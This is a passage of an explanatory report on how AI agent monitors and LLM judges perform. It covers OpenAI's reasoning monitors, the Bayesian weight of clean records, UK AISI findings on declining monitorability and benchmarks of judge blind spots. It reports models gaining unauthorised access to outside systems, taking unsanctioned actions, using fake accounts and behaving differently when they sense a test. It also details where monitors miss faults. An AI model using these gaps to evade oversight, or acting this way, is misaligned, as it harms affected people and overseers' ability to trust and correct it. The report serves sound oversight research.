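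OpenAI expects its models' reasoning to be fairly honest because its training rewards them for reaching good answers and doesn't punish them for what they think on the way. This limits what the company can do with the monitor's findings. If it penalised incriminating thoughts during training, a model might learn to leave them out and misbehave anyway. The monitor would then lose its best evidence and raise fewer alerts, even though the misbehaviour continued. Rewriting the instructions, as OpenAI did after the access case, avoids that risk.

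Even without such penalties, OpenAI warned that changes in training methods, data or scale could make reasoning harder to monitor. It found no meaningful deterioration in two large training runs, but did not rule it out at larger scales. It also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can roughly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. Using the smaller model this way takes more computing power and sometimes slightly reduces ability. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a "monitorability tax", and competition gives companies a reason to avoid them by choosing the larger model.

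By October 2026, OpenAI had added activation probes, which look for warning signs in a model's internal numerical activity instead of its words. Its system also included a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and further automated investigation, and people responded to the findings. Probes could detect something missing from the written reasoning, but they need separate testing.

Most companies cannot copy this arrangement in full, because they use other developers' models and may not be allowed to see the complete reasoning. For its comparison with other developers' models, OpenAI used three that do give access to it, from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A company without that access can still have a strong model read every message and tool call, but OpenAI's monitors did far worse when they saw only actions and outputs.

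## The case that a clean monitoring record proves little

In five months of monitoring at OpenAI, no real conversation reached the highest severity level. Sceptics ask how likely that result would have been if some of the agents had been doing serious harm. The result is good evidence of safety if the monitor would almost certainly have caught them, but if it would probably have missed them, the record would have looked much the same whether or not agents were doing serious harm.

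### How far silence should shift the odds

Suppose the shop is undecided about a new version of its refund agent and gives even odds that it is safe. "Unsafe" here means that the agent sometimes does something seriously harmful. In its first month, the monitor raises no alarm in 95% of safe deployments and in 80% of unsafe ones. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the earlier odds by it:

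odds of safety after silence = odds before × (0.95 / 0.80)

A month without an alarm changes even odds to 1.19 to 1, so it should raise the shop's confidence from 50% to about 54%.

An alarm from the same monitor would be much more informative. Alarms occur in 5% of safe deployments and 20% of unsafe ones, so an alarm raises the chance that the agent is unsafe from 50% to 80%. A monitor can therefore be well worth having even if its clean record deserves little weight.

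| Unsafe deployments with no alarm | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a quiet deployment is safe, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 80% | 1.2 | 54% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 66% |
| 10% | 9.5 | 90% |
| 1% | 95 | 99% |

If the monitor never raised a false alarm, the 54% would rise only to 56%. Prior confidence matters more. Someone who was already 99% sure that the agent was safe would be 99.2% sure after the quiet month. They might well be right, but almost none of their confidence would have come from the monitor.

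A clean record can be strong evidence about one fault and no evidence about another. The shop's judge catches 80% of skipped eligibility checks, but the chance of catching an agent that skips them repeatedly is much higher. An agent that skipped the check a hundred times in a month would almost certainly be flagged at least once, so a month without such flags is strong evidence that the agent isn't skipping checks. The judge has no criterion for altered delivery dates, however, and may pass the hundredth as readily as the first.

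This also limits how much a long record can add. If every month were an independent trial, twelve months without an alert would raise the shop's confidence to 89%. But if the monitor misses the same unsafe deployments every month because it cannot detect what is wrong with them, the shop's confidence after those twelve months is only 54%.

### Showing that the monitor could have sounded

Developers can make a clean record more informative by showing that their monitor works. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, November 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test six claims about the companies' monitoring. Three of the claims are that the monitors cover every internal deployment, that they would detect an agent operating outside the company's control, and that they are themselves trusted.

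An alarm requires all of these conditions to hold, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose a harmful act has a 90% chance of falling within the monitor's coverage, a 60% chance of being recognised if it does, and a 90% chance of being reported once recognised. The act then has only a 49% chance of raising an alarm, which puts the monitor near the middle row of the table.

Coverage can fail without anyone noticing. According to ai.rud.is in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had overlooked an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter that was part of its defences against chemical and biological misuse. If the classifier failed to screen some traffic in those months, the lack of alerts is not evidence that the traffic was harmless.

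A search can miss incidents if it leaves out relevant transcripts. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had overlooked another set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff discovered them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, dating from January.

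Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

That is much better evidence than the first scan, because the four known cases tested the method, but the test was small. A scan with a recall of 47% would find all four about one time in twenty, and Anthropic already knew what those incidents looked like. The result is good evidence that there are not many more incidents of the same kind. It is weaker evidence about harm that needs no internet access, because the first pass did not search for it.

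### Why today's recall may not last

Even if a developer measures its monitor's recall carefully, the result applies only to current models. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examined how well oversight would hold up as models change, drawing on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profit organisations and universities. They divided oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them during training or use, and investigating incidents afterwards. They concluded that all three rely on features of today's models that are not guaranteed to last, and identified more than twenty ways oversight could get harder.

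Monitoring relies heavily on written reasoning, which Taylor and colleagues call the most informative signal currently available. Some experts expect developers to move to latent reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in its internal state instead of in text, while others doubt that it will become dominant. If it did, monitors would have to rely much more on actions. Watching actions provides a baseline in cases where harmful acts are plainly incriminating, but the researchers do not consider it sufficient on its own.

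Today's agents store their memories and send messages to one another in text, which investigators can read. Future agents may store memories as lists of numbers that people cannot read. They may also keep updating their weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour, between sessions, so an investigator might be questioning a model that has changed since the incident.

Audits are less reliable when models recognise a test and adjust their behaviour to it. Researchers found that this was already threatening the validity of some alignment audits, which test whether a model's aims match its developer's intentions.

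UK AISI's summary of the findings, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, says existing oversight techniques largely work well for today's systems and recommends steps to preserve them. It also warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed, because many of the properties it depends on are not routinely tracked. A monitor could slip from the 50% row of the table to the 80% row over a year while its record stayed equally clean.

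UK AISI has since tracked some of these properties in its tests of unreleased models. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. One measure was how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing down its working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The best model tested earlier had solved only problems that would take about six minutes.

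Changing a delivery date so that a refund goes through presumably takes far less thought than a 40-minute maths problem. Maths is an imperfect guide to planning in a shop, but the maths result makes it less safe to assume that an agent must write out a harmful plan before acting on it. Recent models are also better than earlier ones at keeping specified content out of their reasoning when told to, and at getting past monitors that see only their actions. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, as 凤凰网科技 reports, but saw no sign that the decline would reverse on its own.

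### From good behaviour in tests to good behaviour at work

Companies also point to clean results from tests before release. These results are a guide to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both settings. One reason to doubt that it does is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is, or may be, under test. In one test in UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

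A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, and even a model that believes it may behave no differently. The figure matters because of the worst case. Suppose an unsafe model does something harmful once in every 100 opportunities, but never when it considers that it might be in a test. If it never considered this, it would almost certainly do something harmful at least once in 1,000 tests. If it considers it in 960 of them, only the other 40 can reveal the problem, and it has about a two-in-three chance of passing all 40. A perfect score on the 1,000 tests would then raise the shop's confidence in the model from 50% to only 60%.

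The size of the problem depends on how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested differs between tests and real use. A model that was equally suspicious in real use would behave equally well there, at least until something convinced it that nobody was testing it.

A model may behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Newer Claude models behaved better when the researchers examined them. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models' awareness of being evaluated. Good behaviour in the test is consistent with both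 explanations, so it alone cannot show how the models would behave when they see no sign of a test, which is what an operator needs to know.

The experts Taylor and colleagues interviewed also disagreed about honeypots, which are scenarios testers design to bring out misaligned behaviour. If a model misbehaves in one, testers learn that it can behave badly in at least some circumstances. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because the model may have acted for the right reason or may have recognised the test.

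### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of the risks its models posed between February and July. Anthropic raised its risk rating for "misalignment in high-stakes settings" from "very low" to "low". Misalignment here means that a model has aims or tendencies its developer did not intend.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first argues that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. It then argues that severe misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about, and that affects a model's behaviour across the board, is "very unlikely". It rates the catastrophic harm that such misalignment could cause as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Anthropic is thus more confident that such misalignment is absent than that its defences would contain it.

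In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

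Someone could be 99% sure that a model is safe before a quiet month of monitoring because the model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. In that case, the risk is low whatever the monitors find. That reassurance weakens as models become more capable, and a clean monitoring record can't replace it unless the monitoring would have caught a dangerous model.

Jurkovic and colleagues doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If Anthropic's methods would probably have produced a "low" risk rating for a more dangerous model too, the rating is weak evidence that the present models are safe.

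METR (2026) had raised a related doubt in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It questioned how sensitive the company's alignment assessment was, given the models' evaluation awareness. Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not test the monitors themselves. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review. This would matter more if the review were favorable, because a company could block unfavorable ones, but the review is critical, and METR states that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the review's conclusions did not change. The review gives good reason to doubt that Anthropic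 has shown its monitoring to be sensitive enough, but it does not show that the monitoring missed a dangerous model.

### Layers that fail separately

Defenders of monitoring reply that no single monitor has to be reliable, because a company can use several layers. It can audit a model before release, read its reasoning, check its actions and run ordinary security monitoring on its network. Suppose each of three layers raises no alarm in 95% of safe deployments and 50% of unsafe ones. If one layer raises no alarm, confidence that a deployment is safe rises from 50% to 66%. As with OpenAI's several monitors, the benefit of adding more depends on how often they err together. If none of the three raises an alarm, confidence rises to 87% if their errors are independent, but only to 66% if they always err together.

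UK AISI's July incident supports the idea of layers, since its staff learned of the behaviour from general security monitoring. Current monitors also appear to catch a good deal. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, points out that the agents in recent incidents left extensive evidence in their reasoning and logs. In one case, OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. This suggests that a monitor's chance of missing misbehaviour, at least when it is conspicuous, may be well below the 80% in the opening example. However, the evidence is skewed, because an incident that left no traces would be unlikely to be reported.

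Layers can also share a weakness. A judge, a human reviewer and an investigator may all work from the same log, and if the log is wrong, they will all be misled. Rein therefore argues that companies should treat the systems that record and display agents' work as critical to security.

Monitors that read a model's internal activity, such as OpenAI's activation probes, are attractive because they use different evidence. As a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. A linear probe, the simplest monitor of this kind, multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

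score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here the a's are activations, the w's are the probe's weights and b is a constant. If the score passes a threshold, the probe raises an alarm. Researchers set the weights using examples known to contain or lack the behaviour, such as deceptive and honest answers. The calculation itself takes little compute.

A probe still depends on the examples used to train it. If researchers trained it on lies about facts, it might not detect an agent altering a delivery date, and a clean result from the probe would then be no better evidence that this fault was absent than a clean result from the judge. If the researchers used the judge to label the examples, the probe may also miss the faults that the judge misses.

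Researchers can measure how much a probe adds to a judge by planting faults. Suppose they plant 100, and the judge misses 20 while the probe misses 30. If their misses are unrelated, about six faults will escape both. If 18 escape both, the probe has caught only two of the judge's 20 misses and is barely worth having as a second layer, even though it detects 70% of faults by itself.

Taylor and colleagues found that developers had begun using linear probes for some purposes in live products. More advanced ways of examining a model's internals were still experimental, and the researchers did not consider them mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. They also saw promise in training models to be more honest and forthcoming, but the experts disagreed about whether this honesty would carry over to real use.

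## Whether evidence of a fault reaches the monitor

Suppose the shop's judge scores each of the day's million runs out of 5, and the average is normally 4.6. One day the agent deletes 100 customers' account histories, and those runs score 1 instead of 4.6. The average falls by 100 × 3.6 / 1,000,000, or 0.00036, so a dashboard with two decimal places still displays 4.60. More decimal places wouldn't help, because if single runs' scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, chance alone typically moves the daily average by about 0.0008, more than twice as much as the deletions did.

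The judge in this example graded every bad run correctly, but averaging hid the low scores. Charting the number of low scores is an easy fix. If about 50 runs a day normally score 1, the count would jump to 150. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on agent safety, recommends reporting how often violations occur and how bad the worst cases are. It warns that agents on long tasks "can appear safe on averages" while occasionally failing catastrophically. But counting low scores helps only if the judge gives bad runs low scores, which depends on the information available to it.

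### What each kind of monitor can see

The table lists five kinds of evidence a monitor might use, with one fault each could reveal and one it could not.

| Evidence | A fault it can reveal | A fault it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Service metrics | The refund tool keeps returning errors | A refund without the eligibility check, where every call succeeds |
| Final reply | The agent gives up and promises to write again later | A refund of the wrong amount, if the reply states the right one |
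| End state | The wrong amount has left the shop's account | A refund of the right amount without the check |
| Each step on its own | A command that deletes an account | A refund that breaks an instruction from 80 steps earlier |
| Whole trajectory | The missing check | A file sent to a mailing group that includes an outsider |

Service metrics work best when something else has already detected the failure. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested whether five leading models could tell if an agent's run had failed and where the fault began, using 312 generated logs of agents updating tickets, documents and orders. In 216 of the logs, one component picked a valid reference to the wrong record, a later component updated that record, and a final check reported the mismatch. Given only metadata, such as event types, tool names and statuses, the models detected failures almost perfectly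 but located the faulty step at most 0.5% of the time. Given the full log, they located it between 34% and 97% of the time, depending on the model.

The near-perfect detection relied on the final check having reported a failure, and the kettle run had no such check.

Zhu and Pu also built pairs of logs that showed the model identical evidence, although the fault began in different places. The correct answer was that the log was not enough to identify the source. Two of the five models named a single source every time, even when told to check first whether the evidence supported one.

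### Why a better judge may not help

Researchers can find out whether a judge has access to the evidence by planting faults. They copy a faultless run, change one step in the copy, and have the judge grade both versions. Paired discrimination is the difference between the two flag rates:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their faultless originals flagged

A perfect judge scores 1. A judge that flags every run has 100% recall but scores 0, because it also flags the originals.

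Some faults leave the judge's input unchanged. Suppose the shop's judge reads only the customer's request and the agent's reply, and the agent writes the same reply whether or not it ran the eligibility check. The judge is then equally likely to flag the faulty run and the original, so its paired discrimination on that fault is zero. If the model's output is partly random, its verdicts on a single pair may differ, but only by chance.

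This holds for any model, however capable, that relies only on that input. Buying a better judge would not help the shop detect this fault, so the shop would have to show the judge more information.

### A test on a simulated refund desk

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested this on a simulated support desk much like the kettle shop. A scripted agent verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy and checks eligibility. It then refunds the authorised amount or escalates the case, and replies to the customer. The refund tool pays out even if the agent has skipped the eligibility check.

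Mohammadi changed one step at a time in correct runs and replayed the altered calls, so the simulated desk produced the tools' responses. The test set had 400 trajectories, 100 without faults and 50 for each of six faults. One judge saw only the request and the reply, while another saw every step and had instructions to check each one against the written procedure. Both used Qwen 2.5 14B, a small open model with about 14 billion weights.

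| Planted fault | Reply changes? | Recall, reply only | Paired discrimination, reply only | Recall, every step | Paired discrimination, every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Looks up the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Skips the eligibility check | No | 74% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | No | 76% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
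| Stops before finishing | Yes | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |

The reply-only judge was reacting to the type of case rather than to the skipped checks, so its recall of three quarters is misleading on its own. Among the faultless runs, it flagged 13 of 17 full refunds, 10 of 17 refunds with a restocking fee deducted, and 10 of 16 cases where the customer had already received a refund. It flagged none of the other 50, all of which the agent had escalated.

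Mohammadi could plant a skipped check or a wrong amount only in runs that ended in a refund. This judge flagged most replies in those runs anyway, so its recall on these faults was about 75%. The two faulty look-ups occurred in every type of case, including the escalations that the judge never flagged, so its recall on the look-up faults was 34%.

In October, Mohammadi repeated the test with a newer version of the software that runs the model. The reply-only judge's recall on these four faults fell to between 20% and 26%, and its paired discrimination was still zero. An operator who tracked only recall would have concluded that the monitor had become much worse at catching these faults, although it had never been able to detect them. A smaller judge with 8 billion weights flagged 397 of the 400 trajectories, so its recall was 99%, but it could not tell good runs from bad.

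Separating out the faults that led to the wrong outcome doesn't fix this. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of them, but over half of those flags were on runs whose replies were identical to those in the original runs.

The step judge had both more evidence and stricter instructions, so Mohammadi tested the two separately. When the model was told to check each step but saw only the reply, it still could not detect the four faults that left the reply unchanged. When it saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, its paired discrimination on those faults was 0.69, compared with 1.00 when it saw every step and was told to check each one. The stricter instructions mattered mainly for the less conspicuous faults. Without those instructions, the model flagged every skipped check and every wrong amount, but only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order twice.

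### What a clean sheet and a missed promise mean

The step judge raised no false alarms on the 100 faultless runs, but the 95% confidence interval for its true false-alarm rate extends to 3.6%. A judge with that rate would still have about a 2.5% chance of raising no false alarms in 100 runs, since (1 − 0.036)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.025. On a million faultless runs, it would raise about 36,000. Mohammadi calculates that at that rate, if 5% of runs were faulty, only 55% of the judge's flags would be correct.

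The step judge often missed invented promises even though it could see both the promise and the lack of any support for it, so more evidence would not have fixed the problem. In one run, the agent told the customer that it had also cancelled a linked subscription, which no tool response had mentioned. The judge checked all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 92%. It caught a promise of a €10 voucher all eight times, but caught the other three promises only once in 42 runs. In at least 11 of those 41 misses, its written explanation mentioned the invented promise and accepted it. Taking a majority vote over three verdicts tripled the cost without a measurable gain, because the three verdicts mostly had the same mistakes.

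Mohammadi also tried eight rules written in ordinary code. They caught every skipped check, wrong amount, invented product and early stop, with no false alarms. They missed every repeated look-up and every invented promise, because no rule checked the order of the calls or the text of the reply. A ninth rule that required the exact order caught all 50 repeated look-ups. However, when a real agent did the work, the ninth rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the other eight had passed. This supports Anthropic's warning that tests requiring a fixed sequence are brittle.

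These percentages may not hold in operators' own systems, because Mohammadi chose the mix of faults, including how many would leave the reply unchanged, and planted exactly one in each faulty run. In 60 runs by a real agent built on the same 14B model, every refund reply stated the amount the agent had refunded, so a wrong amount would have appeared there. Automatic checks found faults in 13 of these runs, all of them early stops. The step judge flagged only 6 of the 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops in the October test. In the seven runs it missed, the agent's replies read like proper resolutions.

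Both judge models date from 2024 and are much weaker than the best models available in late 2026. A current judge might well catch the invented promises, but it would still miss any fault that left its input unchanged.

### The same test on health records

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, used the same paired design for agents that work with electronic health records. The 416 planted errors included wrong doses, wrong patients and skipped laboratory checks. Six open models with 8 to 120 billion weights served as judges. The table shows their average results when they were told to examine each step.

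| What the judges read | Paired discrimination, answer unchanged | Paired discrimination, answer changed | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The same, plus tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The same, plus tool responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The tool responses mattered most when the error was in the answer itself. If an agent misreports a patient's potassium level, the judge can recognise the error only if it sees the recorded level.

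Showing Ghafouri's judges the agent's reasoning did not improve their overall result, and it lowered paired discrimination on misreported values by 0.18. But OpenAI found that monitors did much better when they could read the reasoning. The difference probably comes from the tasks. Some of OpenAI's tests concerned what had influenced a model, which its actions may not reveal, whereas Ghafouri's judges could check many of the planted errors against the record. Reasoning that repeats a wrong value may also make that value look better supported.

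Ghafouri's results also show the limits of checking only the end state. The benchmark's original grader, which checks answers and orders, passed all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a required laboratory check. The judges flagged 95% of these runs when shown the full trajectory. Agents also made similar mistakes, though rarely, in unaltered runs. Among 587 of these that the grader had passed, a stricter coded check found nine in which the agent rightly placed no order but had never looked up the result that justified that decision.

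Extra material written by the agent can mislead a judge. *Don't Read the Log* (2026) reports a test with agents that generate video clips. When given the agent's account of its work, three open models accepted 78% to 90% of the clips in which a required event was visibly missing. The leading closed models had learned to ignore the account. For each requirement, the paper recommends giving the judge only the evidence that could establish whether it was met. For the kettle refund, the judge would receive the eligibility service's response but not the agent's statement that it had reviewed the case.

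### Faults spread over a long run

A manager might tell the refund agent at step 5 not to refund any order from a batch under investigation, and the agent might refund one at step 85. Neither step looks wrong on its own. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents break a safety constraint from many turns earlier when nobody is trying to mislead them. The rate for GPT-5.5 was 11.5%. The paper also proved that a breach becomes practically certain in an endless run unless the risk at each step shrinks fast enough. With a constant risk of 0.1% per step, the chance of a breach is about 63% after 1,000 steps.

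A monitor that examines one step at a time will miss such faults, and OpenAI has since moved from checking single actions to reviewing whole trajectories. *TRACE* (2026) illustrates that evidence of harm can also consist of weak signals scattered through a run, and *StepSafe* (2026) notes that risk can build up over several steps.

Showing the judge a few neighbouring steps may not be enough. In *SafetyDrift* (2026), a judge that saw a window of three steps caught 57.9% of violations, only slightly more than without the window, and its false-alarm rate rose to 47.1%. A simple statistical model caught 94.7% with a false-alarm rate of 11.8%. It estimates how likely a run is to end in a violation, given the type of task and how risky the run has already become. But someone has to define the risk levels and violations in advance, so the model is little help with novel behaviour.

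Giving a judge the whole run can also be difficult. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) graded agents that use screenshots to operate a desktop computer. A single run can include hundreds of screenshots, and a request that sends them all to a judge can reach 500 megabytes. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models handled such requests. Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors about the size of the request, the number of images or the length of the input. A company could split the run into parts, but the judge might then never see the instruction at step 5 and the refund at step 85 together.

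A model that accepts a long input may not use it well. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports tests of seven monitors on trajectories of 2 to 64 turns. Two were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted the drop. When the input lacked the decisive evidence, accuracy stayed at about 50% at every length.

### What judges get right about single steps

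OSWorld-Pro also tests how well a judge can follow an agent's progress through a long run. The benchmark divides 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, such as adding a chart to a spreadsheet. Human annotators spent more than 5,000 hours recording which subgoal each step pursued, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues scored the judges against these labels using F1, a measure out of 100 that combines precision and recall. The best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, came close to human reviewers at recognising when a step completed a subgoal (94.3 against 97.6). It was much worse at recognising progress (74.7 against 94.1) and feasibility (61.9 against 91.6). Grading a run this way cost about $0.82.

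The judge's weakness in assessing feasibility matters for monitoring because agents often take unexpected routes when they cannot continue as planned. The annotators marked the subgoal infeasible at 15.3% of steps, but the judge did so at only 5.1%. With reasoning switched off, the same model marked it infeasible at 9.7%, so reasoning made the model less likely to flag that an agent was stuck.

Grading steps can still reveal behaviour that the final result does not. In one run, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions. A score based only on the outcome would give that run full marks. Those steps were only wasteful, but an operator would want to know if an agent with access to customer accounts took 59 unexplained steps.

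### Letting the judge look things up

Sometimes the trajectory doesn't contain the fact that reveals the harm. In an example from *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026), an agent sends a slide deck to a mailing group, as requested, but the group includes an address outside the company. A judge that reads only the trajectory finds no harm, because the message looks like routine internal email. To discover the outside address, the judge has to look up the group's membership.

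*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues that judges should be able to inspect files, databases and web pages before reaching a verdict. Some already do, such as the judge in *WeaveBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use computers. That judge is an agent that opens the finished files and investigates suspicious passages in the trajectory.

In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such access helps a judge decide whether an agent has succeeded. Their 155 tasks and 516 trajectories cover web research, files and databases, and office software. For everything except web research, they replayed the agent's actions to rebuild the final state, which the judge could then explore with tools. Access to tools raised the F1 score of GPT-5 mini from 59 to 72 and that of DeepSeek V3.2 from 64 to 77.

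Part of this gain came from recognising good work, which is less useful to a company looking for faults. On presentation tasks, giving GPT-5 mini tools reduced the share of successful runs it rejected from 67% to 29%. The share of failed runs it passed hardly changed, rising from 14% to 16%. Even with tools, the two models passed between 35% and 57% of failed runs on file and database tasks. These figures assume that the benchmark's "positive" cases are successful runs, as its labels suggest.

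The choice of model also mattered. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75 without tools, higher than GPT-5 mini with them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 63 on file tasks with tools and 70 without them. Newer models would probably do better, but Shi and colleagues found that DeepSeek's errors seldom came from failing to check the evidence. More often it misread what the tools returned or reasoned badly from correct evidence.

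In one case, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a separate folder. The judge confirmed that one copy of each file was still outside the folder and noted that a strict reading of the task forbade this. It passed the run anyway on the grounds that the agent's interpretation was "defensible".

A judge that queries a live system also sees only its current state. If someone removes the outside address from the mailing group before the judge looks, the evidence may be gone unless the company has kept a snapshot. Queries cannot replace the trajectory either, since the payment database would not show whether the agent had checked eligibility.

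## How well judges recognise faults they are shown

Mohammadi's step judge was shown every invented promise and still passed most of them. Other researchers have separately tested how well judges recognise faults they are shown, using runs whose faults the researchers already knew. Their results vary greatly with the kind of fault and with how they counted.

### What a high agreement figure can hide

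Many studies report only how often a judge's verdicts match the true labels. In the earlier example, the shop's judge was right in 947 of 1,000 runs (94.7%), so by that measure it does worse than a judge that passes every run without reading it (98%).

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

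The shop's judge flags 6.5% of runs, and 2% of all runs are faulty. If it flagged runs at random, it would flag a faulty run in 0.065 × 0.02 = 0.13% of cases and pass a faultless one in 0.935 × 0.98 = 91.63%. Chance agreement is therefore 91.76%, and kappa is (94.7 − 91.76) / (100 − 91.76), or about 0.36. A perfect judge scores 1, and the judge that passes everything scores 0 because its 98% agreement is no higher than chance.

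Raw agreement can be much higher than kappa. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, cites a judge with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59.

Kappa also depends on how common faults are. If half the shop's runs were faulty, the same judge, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, would have a kappa of 0.75. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports an extreme case. Three people rated legal reasoning and gave nearly everything top marks, so their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.09 to 0.14 even though their ratings agreed well. An operator who wants to catch faults will learn more from recall and the false-alarm rate, reported separately, than from either summary.

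Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, calculated raw agreement and kappa for 21 judges from nine providers. On MT-Bench, the set of chatbot comparisons from Zheng and colleagues' 2023 paper, raw agreement with human votes exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points. The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 84.9% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.51. The researchers attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about a third. But with chance agreement at that level, 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Their raw figure also leaves out pairs that people called a tie, and the judges probably did badly on those.

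### A ceiling that partly reflects the agents

A similar problem affects the main result of *AgentJudgeBench*, by Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026). They generated 3,808 business workflows in which a model had to choose among 8 to 19 tools and plan a sequence of calls. Five models wrote plans, and six judges, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded them on tool choice, arguments, order and how much of the request they covered. A fixed program set the true scores by comparing each plan with a known correct sequence. Human reviewers checked 120 hard cases and agreed with 92.7% of the program's scores.

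The hard cases used vaguer requests. When the judges had no correct sequence to consult, as is usual in live monitoring, their scores on these cases mostly fell between 77% and 82%, and larger judges did little better than smaller ones. This figure is often read as accuracy, but it measures alignment, which gives partial credit for near misses:

alignment = average of (1 − |judge's score − true score|)

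If a judge gave every plan full marks, its alignment would equal the plans' average true score. The table compares that figure with the six judges' alignment on hard cases.

| Model that wrote the plans | Full marks for every plan | The six judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.5% | 83.3–84.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.0% | 81.1–81.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 75.9–79.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 78.4–81.2% |
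| SmolLM3 3B | 65.5% | 69.0–73.3% |

The judges gained essentially nothing from reading Llama 3.3 70B's plans, and only 6 to 8 points from reading GPT-5.4's. The ceiling therefore partly reflects how good the plans were, and a judge could reach it while missing most of the faults.

The instructions contributed to this, because they told the judges to start from full marks. When Verma and colleagues had them start from half marks, alignment rose by 4 to 6 points on plans from the two smallest models, Llama 3.1 8B and SmolLM3 3B, and by at most one point on plans from the other three. The judges' task was also harder than grading a finished run, because nobody had executed the plans and there were no tool responses to check. Ghafouri found tool responses especially useful.

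### Faults that judges overlook in research work

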